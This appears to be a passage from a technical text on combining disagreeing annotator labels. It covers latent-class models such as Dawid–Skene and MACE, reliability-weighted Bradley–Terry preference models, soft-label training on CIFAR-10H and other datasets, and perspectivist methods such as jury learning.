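Many labelling tasks have more than two categories and more than three annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979) published a model for such cases in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, a year before Hui and Walter's paper. In their best-known example, five anaesthetists used standard forms to rate the health of 45 patients before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. One of the anaesthetists rated every form three times, several weeks apart, so each patient had seven ratings.

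The Dawid–Skene model gives each annotator an error table, with a row for each true category and a column for each label. The entry θ<sub>jkl</sub> is the probability that annotator *j* gives label *l* to an item whose true category is *k*. With two categories, the table contains the annotator's sensitivity, specificity, false-negative rate and false-positive rate. The table shows differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. For example, one anaesthetist might often confuse categories 1 and 2, while another might rate everyone too cautiously.

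If the patients' true categories were known, anyone could fill in the tables by counting. If the tables were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each category for each patient. Since neither is known, Dawid and Skene use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two calculations:

1. Give each patient a starting probability for each category, such as the share of ratings it received. A patient with five ratings of 1 and two of 2 starts at 5/7 for category 1 and 2/7 for category 2.
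2. Fill in the error tables and the prevalences by counting, with each patient split between categories according to these probabilities. The example patient counts as 5/7 of a patient in row 1 of every table and 2/7 of a patient in row 2.
3. Use the new tables and prevalences to recalculate each patient's probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, let *q*<sub>ik</sub> be the current probability that item *i* belongs to category *k*, *y*<sub>ij</sub> the label that annotator *j* gave it, and *N* the number of items. For annotators who label each item at most once, step 2 is

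$$\pi_k = \frac1N\sum_i q_{ik}, \qquad \theta_{jkl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_{i \text{ labelled by } j} q_{ik}}$$

and step 3 is

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{jm\,y_{ij}}}$$

No round of the algorithm can make the observed labels less probable under the model, and Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to reach the best-fitting values. It can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting point.

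*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) fits a Bayesian version of the model to the same ratings. It estimates that about 38% of the patients belonged in category 1, 41% in category 2, 14% in category 3 and 8% in category 4. For patients in category 1, the anaesthetist who rated the forms three times had an estimated 86% chance of giving the correct rating and a 10% chance of giving a 2. Most errors were off by one category. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model assigned one category a probability close to 1. One of the other five had a 60% chance of belonging in category 2 and a 40% chance of belonging in category 1.

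The model's high certainty is based on few data. Each anaesthetist's table has 12 free entries, so the model estimates 63 numbers, including the prevalences, from 315 ratings. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable.

### How one vote can beat two

Step 3 is where the model can overrule the majority. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and prefers reply A, while two annotators who are each right 60% of the time prefer reply B. If each reply was equally likely to be better beforehand, the three votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore

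$$\frac{0.144}{0.144+0.036} = 0.8$$

With equal prior odds, each vote has a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the annotator's accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for the first annotator and 0.41 for each of the others, so it would take six such annotators agreeing with each other to outweigh the first. With these three annotators, the weighted vote always follows the first, so it is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

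The next round of step 2 uses this result. The item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first annotator and 0.8 of an error for each of the other two. Across many items, annotators gain weight if they often agree with other reliable annotators and lose it if they often disagree with them.

The error tables also correct for bias and for how common each category is. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two annotators label an item as category 1 and a third labels it as category 2. The first two mislabel category 2 items as category 1 with probabilities of 40% and 30%, while the third rarely mislabels items from either category. Although category 1 won the vote, the probability that the item belongs to it is only 11%.

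An annotator who chooses label 1 for 90% of items, whatever their true category, has no effect on the result, because each vote is equally probable under both categories. An annotator who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, since the model can reverse their votes. But if too many annotators are always wrong, the model swaps the two categories and reverses the correct votes instead.

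Passonneau and Carpenter used the model on crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words, each in about a thousand sentences, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. For most sentences, it assigned one meaning a very high probability, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Labels can therefore be reliable despite low agreement if there are enough votes and the model can estimate how accurate each annotator is. But these probabilities are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

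### Spammers, difficult items and scarce labels

Later models change the error table, add the difficulty of the item, or bring in information beyond the votes.

MACE, introduced in 2013, is designed to handle annotators who spam. It assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the true label or ignores the item and picks from a few favourite labels. The model therefore describes each annotator with only a credibility score and a list of favourites. With four categories, this takes four free numbers instead of the 12 in a full error table. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, tested MACE on labels from *Phrase Detectives*, an online game in which players mark, among other things, whether a phrase introduces something new to a text or refers back to something mentioned earlier. One player who had admitted to spamming chose "new" almost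 every time, and MACE gave that player a credibility of zero, compared with 0.92 for an established player. Accuracy alone separates such players poorly because "new" is often correct, and the typical confessed spammer was right 55% of the time.

Other models let the chance of a correct answer depend on the item as well as the annotator. In GLAD, from 2009, annotator *j* labels item *i* correctly with probability

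$$\sigma(\theta_j\, e^{\gamma_i})$$

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the annotator's ability and γ<sub>i</sub> is higher for easier items. On a question with two answers, a very hard item brings everyone close to 50%, but no further. Wullschleger and colleagues compare GLAD with models from item response theory, the statistics of school and aptitude tests. The simplest of these uses σ(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>), where β<sub>i</sub> is the item's difficulty. Here a hard enough item can push the chance of a correct answer well below 50%, so the model can represent items that mislead most people. An annotator with an ability of 1 has only a 20% chance on an item with a difficulty of 2.4. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, add difficulty to the Dawid–Skene model, along with how well an item separates good annotators from bad ones and how easy it is to guess.

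Annotators who label only a few items cause a different problem. If someone has labelled three items and agreed with the consensus each time, EM may estimate their error rate at exactly zero. If the model gives an annotator zero probability of labelling a category 2 item as 4, a single 4 from that annotator rules out category 2, however many others chose it. Pullin and colleagues avoid such extremes with a prior that works roughly like eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. An annotator who got three out of three right would then have an estimated accuracy of about 71%. Hierarchical models learn the prior from the data. They assume that annotators come from a common population and pull the estimates for those with few labels towards the population average.

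Learning from crowds also trains a classifier while estimating the error tables. In Raykar and colleagues' 2010 version, the classifier's prediction replaces the prevalence in Bayes' rule, so a comment's content counts as evidence alongside the votes. Many newer methods train the classifier on the raw votes. The classifier predicts the true class, the annotator's error table converts this into a prediction of that annotator's vote, and the loss compares the prediction with the actual vote.

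Suppose a classifier gives a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, and the annotator has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. The predicted chance that this annotator will call the comment toxic is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 63.5%. A vote of "harmless" therefore has a predicted chance of 36.5%, and training on it changes the classifier less than it would if the annotator rarely missed toxic comments.

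When each item has only one label, the basic Dawid–Skene model has no agreement between annotators to use. A shared classifier helps by linking similar items that different people labelled.

### Tests against known answers

Paun and colleagues compared six of these models with majority voting on four datasets that had expert labels. On two of the datasets, all the methods performed almost equally well. On one of these, which concerned the meanings of words, every method was right 99% of the time because nearly all the annotators were very good. On the other two datasets, their performance differed.

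| Method | Whether one sentence follows from another | *Phrase Detectives* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One error table for everyone | 89% | 87% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | not tested |
| Dawid–Skene | 92% | 94% |
| Hierarchical Dawid–Skene | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Annotator ability and item difficulty | 93% | not tested |

Modelling differences between annotators helped, while the two models that ignored them did no better than majority voting. The gain was largest in *Phrase Detectives*, where a few skilled players had supplied most of the labels and many much weaker players had supplied the rest. Majority voting did especially badly on the game's less common categories. Averaged over the four categories, it found 63% of the items that belonged in each, compared with 87% for Dawid–Skene. The hierarchical model did worse there, probably because it pulled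 two very different groups of players towards a single average.

These results fit the theory. Purificato and colleagues showed that voting is optimal under fairly mild conditions when annotators have equal error rates, so a latent-class model adds little unless some annotators are much more accurate than others.

Newer work reaches similar conclusions to the 2018 comparison. Wullschleger and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to their six datasets twice, once with the true answers and once without. On most of the datasets, the two sets of estimates were strongly correlated, so votes alone were enough to roughly estimate annotators' ability and items' difficulty. At recovering the labels, these models performed more consistently across datasets than most alternatives but were not always the best.

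*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured how the method of combining votes affects a classifier trained on the resulting labels. With three, five or seven simulated votes per product, classifiers trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 1.2 to 1.8 F1 points higher than those trained on majority labels. With three votes per product, a simpler rule that weighted votes by reliability tied with majority voting in 29 of 30 comparisons. The gain from Dawid–Skene was consistent but small, and simulated annotators don't share a misunderstanding unless the simulation includes one.

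All of these tests needed items with known answers. They show that latent-class models can recover answers that experts agree on. So far, the improvement in accuracy over voting has ranged from nothing to about six percentage points. The tests can't show how the models perform on questions like the dementia one, which have no expert answer to score against.

### Reliability in a Bradley–Terry model

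Preference data call for scores rather than categories, and the standard Bradley–Terry model treats all annotators alike. Researchers have added reliability to it in two main ways, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets side by side. Write Δ for *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B), the difference between the scores of replies A and B. Crowd-BT, from 2013, assumes that annotator *s* reports their choice faithfully with probability η<sub>s</sub> and otherwise reverses it:

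$$P_s(A \succ B) = \eta_s\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_s)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The alternative multiplies the score difference by a reliability β<sub>s</sub>:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta_s \Delta)$$

A β of 1 gives the ordinary model, 0 describes a random clicker, and −1 describes someone who systematically prefers the worse reply.

The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability, as the chances of choosing the higher-scoring reply show.

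| Score difference | Ordinary model | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | Scaled model, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 86% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 97% |

Crowd-BT suits annotators who sometimes click the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious, while the scaled model suits annotators with imprecise judgment, who struggle with close calls but get the easy ones right. The difference affects training. Suppose reply A scores 3 higher than B and an annotator with η = 0.9 chooses B. Under Crowd-BT, the chance that this vote was a reversal is 69%, so training mostly discounts it.

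*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fits the scaled model with a version of EM that needs no items with known answers. The algorithm alternates between estimating each annotator's reliability, β, and estimating the replies' scores. An annotator's β rises if the replies they choose tend to have higher scores than the ones they reject, and moves towards zero if they choose at random. When the algorithm recalculates the scores, it gives more weight to reliable annotators. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the method outperformed the alternatives and still performed well when many of the annotators were spammers.

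In the scaled model, doubling every score and halving every β leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the overall size of the scores. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is this model's version of the mirror image. To choose between the two versions, a developer must again assume that most annotators prefer the better reply.

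Another model, FactorBT (2019), allows for specific biases. In this model, the annotator will, with some probability, ignore quality and respond to an irrelevant feature, such as a reply's position on the screen. The developer has to specify which features are irrelevant. This is easy for position but harder for length, because some people prefer longer answers.

These methods were built to rank a fixed set of items that annotators compare repeatedly. A reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared, so a neural network must produce the scores. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes preference data this way, with a reward score for each reply to a prompt and a parameter like β for how committed each annotator is. In principle, this works even with one vote per pair of replies, because the network's scores connect each annotator's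 choices to everyone else's.

But the network learns those scores from the same votes, so an annotator's reliability measures how well they agree with scores learned from the other annotators' votes. That is reasonable for a careless annotator, but someone who consistently chooses honesty where most others choose comfort, as in the dementia question, would also get a low β.

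## Soft labels: training on the distribution of votes

A latent-class model estimates how reliable each annotator is. Soft labels skip that step and use the distribution of votes as the training target. The label for the dementia question becomes "60% A, 40% B", and a reward model that predicts 60% for A is exactly correct.

### The loss and its gradient

Let *p*<sub>k</sub> be the share of annotators who chose option *k*, and *q*<sub>k</sub> the probability that the model gives it. The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

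$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

With a majority label, one of the *p*<sub>k</sub> is 1 and the rest are 0, which gives the ordinary loss. The cross-entropy equals the entropy of the vote shares *p* plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the vote shares and the predictions. The entropy measures how divided the annotators are, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the predictions match the vote shares, so the loss is lowest there.

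A classifier computes a raw score *z*<sub>k</sub> for each option and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

Training raises an option's score when the model gives it a lower probability than the share of annotators who chose it, and lowers the score when the probability is higher. The scores stop changing when the probabilities match the vote shares.

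For two replies this becomes the Bradley–Terry model. With Δ again the score of A minus the score of B, the loss for a six-to-four vote is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.4\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − 0.6, which is zero when the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, the same gap as for pooled votes. With a majority label the derivative is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap, so training always widens the gap. The table shows how strongly training on each label changes the gap, with positive numbers widening it and negative numbers narrowing it.

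| Score gap | Predicted chance of A | Push from the soft label | Push from the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.35 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 99.8% | −0.40 | +0.002 |

Under majority labels, the only limits on the gap are shared parameters and regularisation, which penalises large parameters.

### Training on one vote at a time

A developer can get the same result without calculating shares by training on each vote as a separate example. For the ten dementia votes, the total loss is −6 log σ(Δ) − 4 log σ(−Δ), which is ten times the soft-label loss and has its minimum at the same Δ. Fitting a reward model to unaggregated votes is therefore equivalent to using soft labels if every pair has the same number of votes. Otherwise, a pair with ten votes counts five times as much as a pair with two, unless the developer divides each vote's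 loss by the number of votes on its pair.

A model can also be trained on one randomly drawn vote per item on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that the expected loss is then the soft-label loss and the expected gradient is *q* − *p*. Sampling only adds noise, which increases the gradient's average squared length by 1 − Σ*p*<sub>k</sub>². This increase is zero for a unanimous vote and 0.48 for a six-to-four vote.

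The same reasoning applies to data with one vote per pair, such as most of InstructGPT's. If the annotator is chosen at random from the pool, the loss on that vote will on average equal the soft-label loss for the whole pool.

Majority labels don't have this property. They exaggerate the pool's preference, and collecting more votes per pair makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the dementia one, and 60% of the pool always prefers the comforting reply. The comforting reply wins 60% of single votes, 65% of three-person majorities, 68% of five-person majorities and about 93% of 51-person majorities. A reward model that treats these pairs alike would learn score gaps of 0.41, 0.61, 0.77 and 2.5, respectively.

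Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, derive a general version of this result for logistic models. With *m* votes per item, majority labels inflate the scores by a factor that grows like √*m*, while training on every vote recovers the right scale. Majority labels also make the estimated boundary between the two classes less precise. Its variance shrinks only like 1/√*m*, compared with 1/*m* when training on every vote, because a majority label is uncertain, and so informative, only for items on which opinion is almost evenly split, and that range narrows as *m* grows. If the model can perfectly separate the items by majority label, no finite best fit exists, because larger scores always fit better.

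These advantages depend on the model correctly describing how vote shares change with the score. If it assumes the wrong curve, extra votes per item eventually stop improving the estimate from all votes, while the majority-label estimate keeps improving. The majority-label estimate of the boundary can then be more accurate, though its scores are still inflated. The theory also assumes that all annotators apply the same underlying scores and differ only in how much noise they add, which is doubtful for the dementia question.

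Cheng and colleagues tested the predictions on 108 photographs, each with 39 votes, of two similar species of blue bird. Using every vote gave lower classification and calibration errors than using majority labels. The two methods barely differed on the small photographs of CIFAR-10H, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Using every vote was again better on 441 harder images.

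### The CIFAR-10H experiments

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) created CIFAR-10H for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* by collecting 511,400 judgments of 10,000 images in ten categories. They trained eight kinds of image classifier on the vote shares and, for comparison, on ordinary single labels. Training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on 50,000 other images from the same source. On images further from the training data, such as zebras that counted as horses, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 51.4%. The classifiers trained on vote shares were also much less confident when they were wrong.

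Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a more controlled comparison in 2026. They trained a standard image classifier from scratch on 80% of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the rest, repeating this with ten random seeds. In the table below, fit is the cross-entropy with the annotators' vote shares. Lower is better for both fit and calibration error. The last column gives the correlation between the model's uncertainty about an image and how divided the annotators were.

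| Training labels | Fit to votes | Accuracy | Calibration error | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.728 | 85.7% | 7.0% | 0.29 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 6.0% | 0.21 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 9.8% | 0.25 |
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 1.9% | 0.39 |
| One sampled vote per pass | 0.505 | 87.0% | 1.9% | 0.39 |

Label smoothing takes a little probability from the winning category and spreads it evenly over all of them. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both methods need only one label per image.

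Soft labels were clearly better than majority labels on fit and calibration. They were also 1.2 percentage points more accurate, but that is about as large as the typical variation between runs, and mixup was more accurate than either. A developer who only needs the top category therefore gains little from soft labels here. Sampled votes did as well as soft labels on every measure, as the mathematics predicts.

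The researchers also simulated having fewer votes per image by drawing from each image's vote distribution. In the table, "votes in rotation" means training cycles through an image's votes, using one per pass. All figures measure fit, averaged over five seeds.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | One sampled vote per pass | Votes in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
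| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Even with five votes, every method fitted the annotators better than majority labels had in the main comparison. Training on individual votes beat soft labels at every number of votes, most of all on images whose few votes were unrepresentative. This may be because the changing labels stop the model from memorising inaccurate vote shares. The evidence for this advantage is weak, though, because five seeds are too few for any of the differences to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that some of the variation in the table is due to chance.

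Sampling worked best when a new vote was sampled on every pass. When the researchers kept each vote for 50 passes, so that the model trained on only four votes per image in the whole run, fit worsened from 0.503 to 0.669.

As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote distributions across images. The total amount of disagreement stayed the same, but accuracy fell to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The drop is weak evidence that disagreement about particular images is useful. Shuffling also gives most images the wrong category, so training on shuffled majority labels would fail just as badly.

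Peterson and colleagues ran a more informative control, giving every image in a category the same soft label. For one type of classifier, the cross-entropy with human votes on new images was 0.54 after training on ordinary labels, 0.42 with one soft label per category, and 0.34 with a separate soft label for each image. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from general patterns, such as people confusing cats with dogs, and the rest came from information about which images are hard to classify.

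All these results concern image recognition, and the 2026 comparison used one dataset and one type of classifier. Nearly every CIFAR-10H image has a definite subject, which people struggle to make out because the picture is tiny. Annotators who disagree about the dementia question can read both replies clearly, so their disagreement has a different cause.

### Results on other tasks

How much soft labels help depends on the data and the evaluation measure. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods across language and image datasets and found that their ranking depended heavily on the measure. When each item had many votes from good annotators, soft labels worked best both for matching the votes and for finding the correct answer. When the votes were fewer or poorer, training on soft labels and expert labels together usually found the correct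 answer more often.

The same group ran a competition, which Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) describe in *SemEval-2021 Task 12*. Their own baseline models allow a direct comparison on four datasets, using F1 against the accepted answers (higher is better) and cross-entropy against the soft labels (lower is better).

| Task | Votes per item | F1, majority | F1, soft | Cross-entropy, majority | Cross-entropy, soft |
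|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 16.4 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| New or repeated mention (*Phrase Detectives*) | 11.9 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Outdoor scenes | 2.5 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 2.83 | 1.69 |
| CIFAR-10H | 51.1 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 2.61 | 1.05 |

Soft labels did better on both measures every time, even with 2.5 votes per item. But the soft labels for *Phrase Detectives* were not vote shares. They came from MACE, the latent-class model for spotting spammers, which estimates the probability that each answer is correct. For the ten annotators with 70% accuracy discussed earlier, a six-to-four vote gives the majority answer an 84% chance of being right but a vote share of only 60%. If a hundred such annotators split sixty to forty, the probability is almost 100% and the share is still 60%. The probability suits a developer who believes that one answer is correct,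 but predicting what people will choose requires the vote share.

Developers can also use majority and soft labels together. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) gave a network two outputs, one for the single label and one for the distribution of votes, and added their losses. With majority labels as the main target, the extra output raised part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 75.2% to about 76%. On a task about word stems, accuracy rose from 71.3% to between 73.2% and 77.5%, depending on the loss function, but F1 fell slightly.

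Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of it. In their experiments, soft labels improved the fit to the votes on all three datasets. They raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but left it unchanged on politeness ratings and difficult CIFAR-10H images. The argument applies only where the disagreement is legitimate, and vote shares alone aren't enough to tell whether it is.

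Developers who only want better calibration have options that take less work. They can make a trained model less confident by dividing all its scores by one number, the temperature. On CIFAR-10H, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that individual votes were as useful as full distributions for setting the temperature. A version that needed only majority labels cut one classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.6%.

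But a temperature adjusts every item in the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this with 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 votes on whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.49 after training on majority labels, with or without a temperature, and 0.64 after training on soft labels. Label smoothing at five strengths gave correlations between 0.45 and 0.49. Strong smoothing matched the votes slightly better than soft labels on the most contested third of the items, but its error on the clearest third was more than twice as large.

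### Too few votes

A vote share is an estimate, and a few votes give a poor one. If a share *p* of all potential annotators prefers A, the standard error of the share among *n* of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true share of 0.6 and three votes, the standard error is 0.28. All three annotators agree 28% of the time, and the soft label is then identical to a majority label, so training on it pushes the score gap up without limit. Ten votes reduce the standard error to 0.15, and it takes 96 votes to reduce it to 0.05.

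This has a limited effect on training because the model learns from many pairs at once. The loss is proportional to the shares, so errors in them add noise but do not consistently push the scores in one direction. Majority labels, by contrast, always exaggerate in the same direction. The noise becomes a problem if the model has the capacity to memorise individual pairs.

Kohli measured how much of the benefit remains with fewer votes. The table gives the share of the improvement from majority labels to full soft labels that remains, for the sentence pairs and for 990 chatbot conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe.

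| Votes per item | Fit to votes, sentence pairs | Correlation with disagreement, sentence pairs | Fit to votes, chatbot safety | Correlation with disagreement, chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

Three votes are enough for most of the gain in fit, but learning which items are contested takes 20 or more. These figures may be too low for the sentence pairs, because Kohli used all 100 votes on a separate set of items to decide when to stop training. The experiment also kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a limited budget is better spent on more votes per pair or on more pairs.

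Developers can correct for small samples by adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every option before calculating the shares. With half a vote added to each reply, a three-to-nil result gives the winner a share of 87.5% instead of 100%, and the best score gap is 1.9 instead of infinity. In Kohli's experiment, ten votes per item with a correction of this kind matched the votes almost as well as 100 real votes did.

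### Careless votes and missing names

Training on soft labels counts random clicks as opinions. Suppose that 20% of annotators click at random. A six-to-four split among the careful annotators then becomes 58 to 42 on average, which lowers the best score gap only from 0.41 to 0.32. But a reply that every careful annotator prefers gets only 90% of the votes, which limits its score gap to 2.2. Random clicks therefore distort the score gap most in the clearest cases, which is where majority voting works best. A majority of five annotators would still choose the right reply in 99% of those cases.

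Developers usually remove careless annotators before calculating vote shares. Peterson and colleagues showed an obvious image after every 20 judgments and excluded the 14 of their 2,571 participants who scored below 75% on these checks. Such checks don't penalise unusual opinions, because they use questions that nobody disputes, but they miss people who pay attention only when the answer is easy. A developer could instead train on every vote but give less weight to annotators with low estimated reliability. Cheng and colleagues show that this is statistically efficient when the reliability estimates are accurate, but the estimates depend on the assumptions of the latent-class models that produce them.

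A soft label also doesn't record who cast which vote. If a hundred moral questions all split six to four, the same six annotators may have outvoted the same four each time, or the minority may have changed with every question. The soft labels are identical in both cases, so the reward model predicts a 60% chance that any given annotator chose the majority answer. In the first case, it could have predicted every vote correctly if it had been given the annotators' identities.

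Leaving out who cast each vote can affect which reply should win. Suppose that six of the ten annotators in the dementia example have cared for a relative with dementia, and five of them prefer A. Of the other four, only one prefers A. If 30% of the chatbot's users have been carers, and users think like the annotators in their group, 42.5% of users would prefer A, so B would win. To make this correction, a developer needs the individual votes and a record of who cast them, not just "60% A".

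## Perspectivism: modelling each annotator or group

Perspectivists would keep all ten dementia votes and a record of who cast them, because they think people who disagree about such a question can each be making a valid judgment. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces the idea to a 2015 paper in which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement can reflect different interpretations of the same item. In 2021, Valerio Basile and colleagues argued that researchers should also consider disagreement when evaluating models. Xu and Jurgens credit Federico Cabitza and colleagues with formalising perspectivism in 2023, as a call for models that combine many viewpoints instead of reducing them to a gold label.

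Plank prefers the term "human label variation" because "disagreement" suggests that two people who choose different labels can't both be right. Plank still counts slips of attention as errors.

Perspectivists make two claims, and the weaker one is that datasets should include every annotator's label. Plank asks researchers to release individual labels even if they can do so for only a small part of the data. This claim is easy to accept because anyone can calculate a majority label or a vote share from individual votes, but nobody can recover the individual votes from those summaries. The Dawid–Skene model also needs individual votes. The main drawback is the privacy risk, since the records may reveal annotators' political views or sexual orientation.

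The stronger form of perspectivism holds that developers should train and score models without assuming a single correct answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why there may not be one. The task may be too vague to have a right answer, or reasonable people who fully understand it may still disagree. Many researchers who train on individual annotators' labels don't go this far, and use those labels only to predict the majority label more accurately.

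### Predicting each annotator's label

Most of these models begin with a network that converts a text *x* into a list of numbers, *h*. All annotators share this network. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, then gave each annotator *j* a separate output layer, or head:

$$p_j(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(W_j h + b_j)$$

The weights *W*<sub>j</sub> and *b*<sub>j</sub> belong to that annotator alone. If annotators 3, 8 and 12 labelled a post, the loss compares the predictions of heads 3, 8 and 12 with those annotators' labels and ignores the other heads. Each head learns only from its own annotator's labels, but the shared network learns from all of them. For a new post, every head predicts a label, even if its annotator never labelled a similar post. A developer who needs one answer can take a majority vote of the predictions.

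A separate head for each person becomes impractical with thousands of annotators who label little. Embedding models instead describe each annotator with a short list of numbers, *e*<sub>j</sub>, and use one output function φ for everybody:

$$p(y \mid x, j) = \text{softmax}\big(\phi(h, e_j)\big)$$

In a simple version for two replies, the chance that annotator *j* prefers reply A could be σ(*u* + *v e*<sub>j</sub>), where *u* is A's general advantage and *v* is how far the choice depends on valuing comfort over honesty. Suppose *u* is 0.3 and *v* is 2 for the dementia question. An annotator with an *e* of 1, who has usually favoured comfort, has a 91% chance of choosing A, compared with 15% for one with an *e* of −1. For two replies that differ only in an arithmetic mistake, *v* would be close to zero and both annotators would get nearly the same prediction. Real embeddings have more numbers,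 and training determines what they represent.

A quicker approach is to give a large language model an annotator's ID number, or some of their earlier labels, and ask it how that person would label a new item.

Group models combine the labels of similar people, so each part of the model has more data. The groups can be demographic or come from the labels themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster. This predicted labels better than either majority-label models or models of individual annotators, and took less computation than training one model per person. (Multiple-truth models such as NUTMEG also work with groups, but estimate a correct label for each.)

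### Choosing a jury

A model of every annotator still leaves the developer to decide whose predictions should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that decision explicit. Their system works in four steps:

1. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, such as six women and six men, or three carers and two other people.
2. The program fills the seats at random with annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
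3. The model predicts each juror's label. The jury's verdict is the majority vote or, for ratings, the average.
4. The program repeats the draw, 100 times in the main experiments, and reports the median verdict and how often the juries differed.

The ten dementia annotators show how much the choice of jury can matter. Five of the six carers prefer reply A, but only one of the other four annotators does. The table gives the share of possible five-person juries that would choose A if the model predicted all ten votes correctly.

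| Carers on the jury | Other jurors | Juries that choose A |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% |

With the same data and model, a developer who gives carers three seats gets A, and one who gives them a single seat gets B. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict, or vary the jury with the subject, for instance by seating more women when a comment concerns women.

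Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model combined embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the annotator's demographic groups. On new comments, its predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average. A version without annotators' identities was off by 0.81 points, and a standard classifier, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was off by 0.90. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (an average error of 1.12 points) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the full model was about equally accurate for both (0.65 and 0.62).

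Some of this improvement probably comes from learning how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier finding that adding only a fixed correction for each annotator made a toxicity model far more accurate at predicting individuals' ratings. A model can easily predict the ratings of someone who rates everything one point above average without any information about which comments that person finds offensive.

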